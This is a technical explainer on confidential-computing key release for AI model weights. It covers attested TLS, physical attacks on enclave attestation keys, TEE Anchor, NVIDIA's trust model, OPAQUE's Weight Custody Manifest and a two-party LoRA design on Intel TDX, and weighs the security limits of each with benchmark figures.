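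Gu and colleagues prove by hand that an attacker who has stolen only the certificate key has a negligible chance of recovering the client's secret, except by guessing it. The proof assumes that nobody can forge evidence, that $y$ and the keys derived from it never leave the virtual machine, that the client's agent never releases traffic early, and that TLS itself is sound. The second assumption requires trusting the virtual machine's operating system and TLS software. The proof does not cover resumed connections or data sent before the handshake finishes.

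TLSLatch can also check both ends of a connection, so it could cover a prediction enclave that connects to a key service in another virtual machine. In tests on Hygon processors, 1 KB requests finished 57 to 66 percent sooner than with an open-source gateway that wraps one encrypted connection in another. For 64 MB transfers, TLSLatch was 44 to 82 percent faster than Alibaba Cloud's scheme, which encrypts the data a second time. Both alternatives do more encryption, so the figures mainly show the time the extra layer adds. The time saved would matter more for a patient's records than for a model key, which is tiny.

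### Physical attacks on the attestation key

Every design so far assumes that the processor's signature is genuine. In 2025 researchers published two practical attacks on enclaves, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that need physical access to a server. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) explains that both expose enclave memory, where Intel's SGX and TDX keep their attestation keys. Someone who recovers such a key can sign false evidence.

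Guards at the hospital's data centre then can't prevent the attack if the gate trusts any valid signature. The attacker needs only one server of an accepted kind, which may be in their own workshop, and can make its evidence contain the approved program's exact hash. The nonce will be correct, and so will the binding to the connection, because the attacker's server really is at the other end. The access list can't catch this because it compares hashes that the attacker now controls.

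The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted weights. If the key service also requires an account login, as AWS and Azure do, the attacker would need that too.

A lasting fix requires new hardware. Current server processors encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and both attacks exploit this. Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted this class of attack, but Intel has discontinued it, partly because it was slow. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

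Intel and AMD responded to WireTap, another of the 2025 attacks, with security announcements but no CVE. Sardar compares the missing scores with the 7.5 score for CVE-2026-33697 and concludes that attested TLS is among the weakest links in the field. The comparison is limited evidence for this, because the unscored attacks are ones that the makers exclude from their guarantees, and they could also harm a cloud customer.

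### Which organisation has the machine

Until the hardware changes, a key service can check who controls the machine, because these attacks require physical access to it. AMD already offers a partial way to do this, in which a cloud provider's processors sign evidence with a key that AMD issues to that provider, so the signature shows whose cloud the machine belongs to. This covers only AMD's chips, and AMD intends it for cloud companies. Intel proposed Platform Ownership Endorsements as a countermeasure to the physical attacks. A machine's owner signs a certificate containing the machine's unique identifier, and the verifier compares that identifier with the one in Intel's own certificate for the chip. This works only for SGX and TDX.

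Sakurai, who works at the Japanese company Acompany, generalises the idea in TEE Anchor:

1. The organisation reads each processor's unique identifier from signed evidence or from the chip maker's certificate.
2. It puts the identifier in a certificate that it signs itself, and publishes the certificate.
3. When an enclave presents evidence, the verifier first makes all the usual checks.
4. It then checks the organisation's certificate and compares the two identifiers. If they differ, it rejects the machine.

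A stolen attestation key fails at step 4 because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the processor it came from. Sakurai uses the processor's identifier rather than its attestation key because the key changes with every firmware security update. If the organisation sells a server or suspects that one has been compromised, it can revoke that server's certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

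The check added about 5 milliseconds to verification on both TDX and SGX, and issuing a certificate took 6 to 7 milliseconds. TEE Anchor also handles AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's enclaves, though Sakurai tested the Arm version on an emulator because no production hardware existed. An alternative scheme that relies on TPM chips needs about 550 milliseconds for a hardware TPM to sign. The Proof of Cloud Alliance instead keeps a shared public registry of machines and their locations, but adding a machine requires a majority vote and evidence that is laborious to gather, such as members witnessing the machine in person. A customer with only Intel servers would gain little from TEE Anchor over Intel's own endorsements.

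Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor also mitigates diversion and relay attacks on attested TLS. The argument is convincing for diversion, since an outsider cannot take apart a server in the organisation's care. The argument about relays depends on connection keys leaking only through physical attacks. Sardar and colleagues also consider leaks caused by software bugs and poor random numbers. If a key leaked that way from one of the organisation's own servers, the relayed evidence would carry an approved identifier and pass the check.

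The certificate is also only as reliable as the organisation's control of its buildings, staff and suppliers. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines. If the hospital rents servers, TEE Anchor would protect its model key from an outsider with a machine elsewhere, but not from the cloud company that certifies the rented servers.

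## 2026: release rules signed by several parties and shipped with the model

So far the hospital has owned the disease model and someone else has owned the computers. Suppose instead that the hospital buys the model from a company, the builder, and runs it in its own data centre so that patients' records never leave the building. The hospital is now the operator, and the builder needs to keep the model secret from it.

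AI companies face growing demand to install valuable models on infrastructure their customers control, including sovereign clouds, which stay within one country's legal borders (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). Once the weights leave its servers, a company has a contract but no technical means of enforcing it. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* points out that a customer with readable weights could copy them and stop paying.

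Conference slides by the security company DigiCert describe who currently trusts whom when a hospital uses AI. The AI vendor trusts the hospital not to extract the model, the hospital trusts the vendor not to take its scans, and patients trust everyone not to reuse their scans for training.

The gate therefore has to protect both the hospital and the model's builder. Protecting the builder is harder because the gate must keep out the hospital's own administrators, who control the servers and can open them. If the model key were in the hospital's AWS account, those administrators could also rewrite the key's policy, so the builder needs a release rule that the hospital cannot change alone.

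### NVIDIA's division of labour

NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs that run most large models, has published a reference architecture for this setting. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among seven roles and specifies what each role must not be able to reach:

| Role | Supplies or controls | Has no access to |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, virtual machine image, release policy | The customer's systems, stored data and logs |
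| Enterprise data owner | Approved users, permitted data, logging and retention | Readable weights and model keys |
| Platform operator | Servers, firmware, network, launch of the virtual machine | Readable weights, model keys, the running program's memory |
| Confidential computing software provider | Startup code, attestation and measurement tools | Model keys, unless it also runs the key service |
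| Application developer | Gateway, user interface, authorisation | Readable weights and model keys |
| Key-release authority | Expected values, verifier settings, key service | Administration of servers and virtual machines |
| End user | Prompts and files | The model's internals |

One organisation can fill several roles. The hospital would be the data owner and the platform operator, and it might also write the application.

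NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the order of events for a confidential virtual machine. With the hospital as customer, it goes like this:

1. The builder creates and signs the virtual machine's image, encrypts the weights and writes the release policy. It loads the keys and the policy into a key service on the hospital's premises.
2. The hospital's platform team configures the firmware and the host software, and puts the GPUs into confidential mode.
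3. The team launches the builder's image.
4. The verifier issues a nonce. A program in the virtual machine collects evidence about the processor, the GPU and the image, all tied to that nonce.
5. The verifier compares the evidence with the expected values and the policy.
6. The key broker confirms who is asking and what the verifier concluded, then sends the model key over a secure channel.
7. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting requests.

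The verifier rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or measurements, disabled security features, and GPUs in an unapproved state. It also rejects evidence that depends on certificates the chip maker has revoked.

Step 1 raises the question of who administers a key service in the hospital's building. NVIDIA assigns this to the key-release authority and by default keeps that role away from the servers. But it lists a compromised key-release administrator among the remaining threats, so the builder should not want a hospital employee in the job. An outside company could do it, but that would add one more party to trust.

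The version for containers, which are software packages that each hold a program with its libraries, is less reassuring on this point. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for Kubernetes, a system that places containers on machines, the software provider and the platform operator register the expected values, including those for the program's image. Read literally, this lets the hospital's own team help decide which program will pass. The builder still signs the image and defines the policy, so a careful builder would have the policy check that signature as well as the registered values.

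In October 2026 NVIDIA added a way to run the same protections on dedicated servers without a virtual machine layer, which lets AI developers manage their own software on other companies' hardware. According to 新浪网's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, Cohere plans to add it to Model Vault and Google Cloud is extending support to one of its GPU machine types. CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure and several server makers also support NVIDIA's confidential computing. Support for the hardware is broad, but that doesn't show how many builders already use it to keep weights from a customer.

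### Checking the processor and the GPU together

A large model's weights spend most of their time in GPU memory, so the builder needs evidence about the GPU as well as the main processor. The GPU's report has its own chain of trust. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how to verify it for NVIDIA's Hopper generation. The GPU supplies the public keys of its attestation key and its device identity, and the verifier links them to NVIDIA's certificates, then checks the report's signature. If these checks pass, they establish that the chip is a genuine NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode.

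The GPU report does not identify the program that will use the weights. That information comes from the processor's measurement. *C8s* (2026), which describes a confidential version of Kubernetes, notes that a GPU in confidential mode must be paired with a processor that also supports enclaves, and treats the processor as the trust anchor. The builder needs both checks:

$$\text{release } K_M \Rightarrow \text{processor evidence accepted} \ \wedge\ \text{GPU evidence accepted}$$

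Both reports must also describe the same server. NVIDIA ties them to one nonce, which shows that both are recent but does not by itself prove that the two chips are in the same machine. The measured program in the virtual machine provides that link by collecting the report from the attached GPU.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) links the GPU report to the Intel TDX quote on a network of machines that strangers own. Early in startup, a small agent obtains the GPU report, adds details about the machine, and places both in the quote's free field, so that one signature covers everything. The field holds only 64 bytes, so the agent presumably stores a hash. A key broker has Intel's verification service check the quote, compares the measurements with recorded values, and only then releases the key that decrypts that virtual machine's disk.

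After the checks, the weights must stay encrypted as they move between chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts both the connection between processor and GPU and NVLink, the fast connection among GPUs. The 2025 design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic did not cover links between accelerators. The GPU releases the keys for these protected sessions only after its attestation chain validates.

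### One server, many programs

A measurement taken at startup can be too broad for a customer's data centre. Kubernetes runs programs in pods, which are groups of containers that run together. In the main mode of Confidential AI's system, C8s, the enclave is a whole server, and the processor measures it before anyone knows which pods it will run, so two pods on that server have identical evidence. If the broker checked only that evidence, any pod on the server could fetch a key intended for another.

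Kubernetes normally solves this by having its control plane, which assigns pods to servers, issue each pod an identity. But the customer may run the control plane, so Confidential AI treats it as hostile and had to give each program an identity that comes from inside the measured server. The company's broker, which also runs in a confidential virtual machine, refuses the key to a pod that runs a different image or the right image with different startup arguments. It checks the arguments because they can change what an approved program does.

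NVIDIA avoids the shared evidence by launching each pod in its own measured virtual machine. In this design, the release policy covers the machine, the program, and the rules for running the program.

### What NVIDIA leaves to the parties

NVIDIA says its design protects against an administrator who reads the virtual machine's memory, takes weights from a disk, or attaches ordinary debugging tools. It does not cover denial of service, which hardly matters to a builder whose customer would only be cutting off its own patients. The other gaps are more serious:

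- A malicious image from the model provider.
- Vulnerable inference code inside the virtual machine.
- An application that logs users' data.
- A compromised administrator of the attestation or key service.
- Side channels and physical attacks.

The first gap is a problem for the hospital. The builder writes the image that will read patients' records, and the attestation check will pass because the image is the one the builder approved. NVIDIA says the parties can usually agree on signed files, permitted network connections and logging rules without reading each other's source code. It acknowledges that code handling customers' data may still need source review, an outside audit or reproducible builds, and a hospital is a clear case. In the meantime, the hospital controls the network around the virtual machine, so a program could send records to the builder only through a route the hospital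 had permitted.

Physical attacks are a problem for the model's builder. When a customer vouches for its own servers, as an organisation does in Sakurai's TEE Anchor, the builder gets little reassurance. A contract and the cost of the attack still deter a hospital, but may not deter a customer who wants a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

NVIDIA's release policy is stored in a key service, but a policy can also ship with the model. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open specification for such a policy, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). It is a developer preview and comes with a software kit and a public test suite.

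"WCM protects the model from the customer," Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, told Pogorelec. The fullest account of the design is Siddique's explanation in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, so it comes from the company that made WCM.

A manifest is a small signed file, separate from the weights. It contains:

- A hash that identifies the exact weights.
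- The measurements of the serving programs that may receive the model key.
- The evidence the platform must supply, for example from a GPU as well as a processor.
- Signatures by the builder and by the custodian, the party that runs the key service.

WCM identifies the weights by hash, which makes its rule stricter than SeSeMI's, where a model's name is a label and the owner can replace the file it refers to. A retrained disease model therefore needs a new manifest. This is less convenient for the builder, but anyone reviewing the manifest can see which version of the model and which program the two parties approved together.

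WCM can also connect to Model Signing, an Open Source Security Foundation project for proving who published a model. Siddique treats this separately from key release. A publisher's signature shows where the weights came from, but it doesn't determine whether a particular machine is currently allowed to decrypt them.

The builder and the custodian must both sign the rule, so neither can change it alone. The custodian could block a careless program that someone at the builder had approved, and the builder could block a program that exports weights if the hospital persuaded the custodian to accept it. The hospital has no signature unless it is the custodian, and then it would be running the service that is supposed to refuse it. An independent custodian makes more sense, though the hospital should then examine the manifest as carefully as the builder does, since the approved program will read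 its records.

Because these are digital signatures, an outsider can check them years later. SeSeMI's encrypted list updates offered no such proof.

### From challenge to sealed key

When the hospital starts the model, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The serving program asks the key broker for a challenge, which works only once.
2. The program creates a temporary transport key pair. The processor's evidence, and the GPU's where the policy requires it, covers the challenge, the program's measurement and the transport public key.
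3. The broker checks the certificate chains, signatures, revocation status and freshness, and looks for the measurement in the approved manifest.
4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model key with the transport public key. OPAQUE calls this sealing, although it differs from the sealing of files in SGX.

If a relay passed on another machine's evidence, it would receive a key it could not open. The rule can be written as

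$$\text{release } K_M \iff \mathrm{id}(m) = \mathrm{id}_{\text{pinned}} \ \wedge\ \mathrm{signed}_{B,C}(m) \ \wedge\ V(e, n) \ \wedge\ E \in A(m)$$

Here $m$ is the manifest, and $\mathrm{signed}_{B,C}$ means that both the builder and the custodian have signed it. $V(e,n)$ means that the evidence $e$ is genuine, unrevoked and tied to the unused challenge $n$. $E$ is the program's measurement, and $A(m)$ is the set of measurements the manifest accepts.

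### Why valid signatures are not enough

The condition $\mathrm{id}(m) = \mathrm{id}_{\text{pinned}}$ is needed because two valid signatures don't make a manifest trustworthy. A valid signature shows only that the holder of some key signed the file, so anyone can generate two key pairs, write a manifest and sign it with both. If the broker accepted any manifest that arrived with a request, the requester could choose its own release rule.

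Siddique's article for the Agentic AI Foundation therefore has the broker store the identity of the approved manifest in advance, which it calls pinning. The broker then ignores any other manifest, even one with valid signatures. Giving the broker the genuine keys of the builder and custodian would solve part of the same problem. Pinning also blocks an old manifest that both of them signed before finding a flaw in the program it approves, which a signature check would still accept because the signatures remain valid indefinitely.

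The rule's authority then depends on whoever sets the pinned value. Someone who could change it at the broker would have the same power as an AWS administrator who can replace a key's policy. Siddique separates deciding which manifests to trust from verifying evidence and delivering keys, and says each needs explicit configuration. The signatures make a bad change harder to prepare and easier to prove afterwards, but they do not protect the broker's own settings, which need the kind of rollback protection that Palaemon and Nimble provide for access lists.

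### Permission that runs out

In SeSeMI, an enclave that already holds the model key can keep using it after the owner's approval has ended. WCM requires the serving program to renew its authorisation within a set interval. If it fails to, it must stop answering requests and wipe the key.

Suppose the builder learns at noon that the approved program leaks records, and the renewal interval is six hours. Once the builder and the custodian have withdrawn the program, its next renewal fails, so the last copy should stop by six in the evening. The hospital could not keep it running by blocking the refusal, because the program also stops if it receives no reply. A shorter interval would stop the program sooner, but then a brief failure of the broker would interrupt patients' predictions.

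The program needs a clock that the hospital's administrators cannot turn back, and Siddique tells deployment teams to choose a suitable time source. The program also has to wipe the key and the decrypted weights from memory. The reference kit is written in Python, where software can mark a key as deleted while copies survive in memory, and Siddique acknowledges that changing the key's state in Python does not prove that the memory is clean. The same problem applies on a larger scale to the decrypted weights, which the program loaded into GPU memory when it started.

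### What the tests covered

Siddique ran the public example with version 0.28.2 of the kit. The example creates a manifest, signs it with a builder's key and a custodian's key, and pins it at the broker. A request with the approved measurement got the key. A second request, with a modified program's measurement and a new challenge, was refused with the stated reason that the measurement was not in the accepted set.

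The example tests little beyond the decision rule. According to Pogorelec, the broker and the serving program run in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The example uses no enclave and loads no weights.

The test suite has similar limits. All 91 checks pass, at four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10 checks. They cover manifest signatures, release decisions, run-time key handling, and models derived from other models. They use synthetic certificates in place of the chip makers' own and do not cryptographically verify GPU evidence. Siddique calls the run a self-test, not an independent certification. A programmer can use it to check whether the logic follows the specification. A builder deciding whether to send its weights to a customer would need a test on the machine that would receive them, and would care most about the GPU check that the suite leaves out.

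OPAQUE told Pogorelec that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud, and that two independent builds of the kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. The matching output is good evidence that the build is reproducible, but not that the code is secure.

WCM cannot detect evidence signed with a key that an attacker has extracted from a chip, and this limit matters most when the chip is on a customer's premises. Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE refers readers to research on such attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

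Siddique argues that an open format needs independent implementations. As of early December 2026, no other company appears to have announced one or said that it ships models with these manifests. For now, WCM is one company's well-documented proposal, and a builder could adopt its ideas (the joint signature, the pinned rule, the renewal interval) without using the format.

### Two owners who each check for themselves

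NVIDIA and OPAQUE both place a key service between the parties. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) describes a design without one. Its setting has a client, such as a hospital, with confidential text, a specialist company with a private adapter, and a cloud company that neither trusts.

An adapter is a small addition that specialises a public language model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the specialist leaves each base weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product the model adds to it:

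$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of rows in $A$ and columns in $B$. Li and colleagues use $r = 16$ and $\alpha = 32$, so the scale is 2. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, $W_0$ has a million numbers and the adapter has only 32,000. The base model is public, so the only secrets are the key to the adapter and the client's prompt.

The service runs in a TDX virtual machine. Each party deals with it directly:

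1. The specialist and the hospital open separate TLS connections, and each sends its own random challenge.
2. The service returns a TDX quote. Its free field contains a hash that covers the challenge, the service's TLS public key, the session, the record of how the machine started, and whether the connection belongs to the owner or the client.
3. Each party checks that the quote is genuine, that Intel's latest security status for the platform is acceptable, that the software is what it approved, and that the hash matches its own connection.
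4. The specialist sends the adapter's key. The service decrypts and loads the adapter in protected memory.
5. The hospital sends its prompt and receives the answer over its own connection.

As with SeSeMI's double list, both parties must accept the same program before it has both secrets. But no third party stores the keys, so an attacker has no central service to break into. The drawback is that someone has to verify the machine and send the key again after every restart, which in a cloud can happen whenever the provider does maintenance. The design also assumes that the TLS private key never leaves the virtual machine, which Sardar and colleagues question in attested TLS.

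Li and colleagues also worried that an approved program might use the wrong files. A program could check a file's hash and then open it again after someone had swapped it. Their loader checks the data in memory and passes those same bytes to the inference engine. An adapter could also load with a scale of zero and change nothing, so the service checks its shape and scale before attaching it. In a small test on two prompts with the two larger models, the working adapter changed the answers, while a zero scale gave the same output as no adapter.

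Before one experiment, an automatic update accidentally tested the gate by changing three entries in the virtual machine's startup record. Intel's status for the platform was still up to date, but the specialist's check refused the key because the startup record no longer matched. The refusal was correct, but this requirement is inconvenient for operators, who must get both parties to approve each update first. Across 12 restarts of a smaller machine, both parties completed all 144 of their sessions. In a separate test, the receiving program rejected every deliberately mismatched package.

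The protected service gave exactly the same answers as the unprotected program for three models on 400 dialogue tasks, 100 short summaries and 32 sets of meeting minutes. On a virtual machine with 32 GB of memory, Li and colleagues measured these times:

| Measure | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| From receiving the key to being ready | 9.40 s | 19.19 s | 28.98 s |
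| Average request to the protected service | 1.824 s | 6.837 s | 11.066 s |
| Same work without the service around it | 1.593 s | 6.567 s | 10.803 s |
| Added time | 0.231 s | 0.270 s | 0.263 s |

The added quarter of a second is small and nearly the same for every model. But both measurements were made inside the same kind of TDX virtual machine, so the comparison leaves out any overhead from TDX itself. After a restart, the largest model took about two and a half to three minutes to become ready.

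The design's main obstacle is speed, because it runs everything on the main processor. In a matched test, the 8-billion-parameter model produced 1.98 tokens per second there and 72.45, about 37 times as many, on an NVIDIA H20 GPU in confidential mode. Li and colleagues think the processor version suits work that can wait, such as drafting minutes, and that live conversation with a model of that size needs a confidential GPU. They verified the H20's attestation evidence before using it, but ran it only as a speed comparison in a different data centre. They did not combine a GPU with the two-sided release, which would require each party to check evidence from both Intel and NVIDIA.

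The prototype serves one adapter per virtual machine. Several specialists could share a machine only if the service kept their keys and their clients' working data apart. Li and colleagues also leave side channels open, including attacks on TDX in which the host counts a program's instructions. The timing of replies can also reveal something about a prompt's length.
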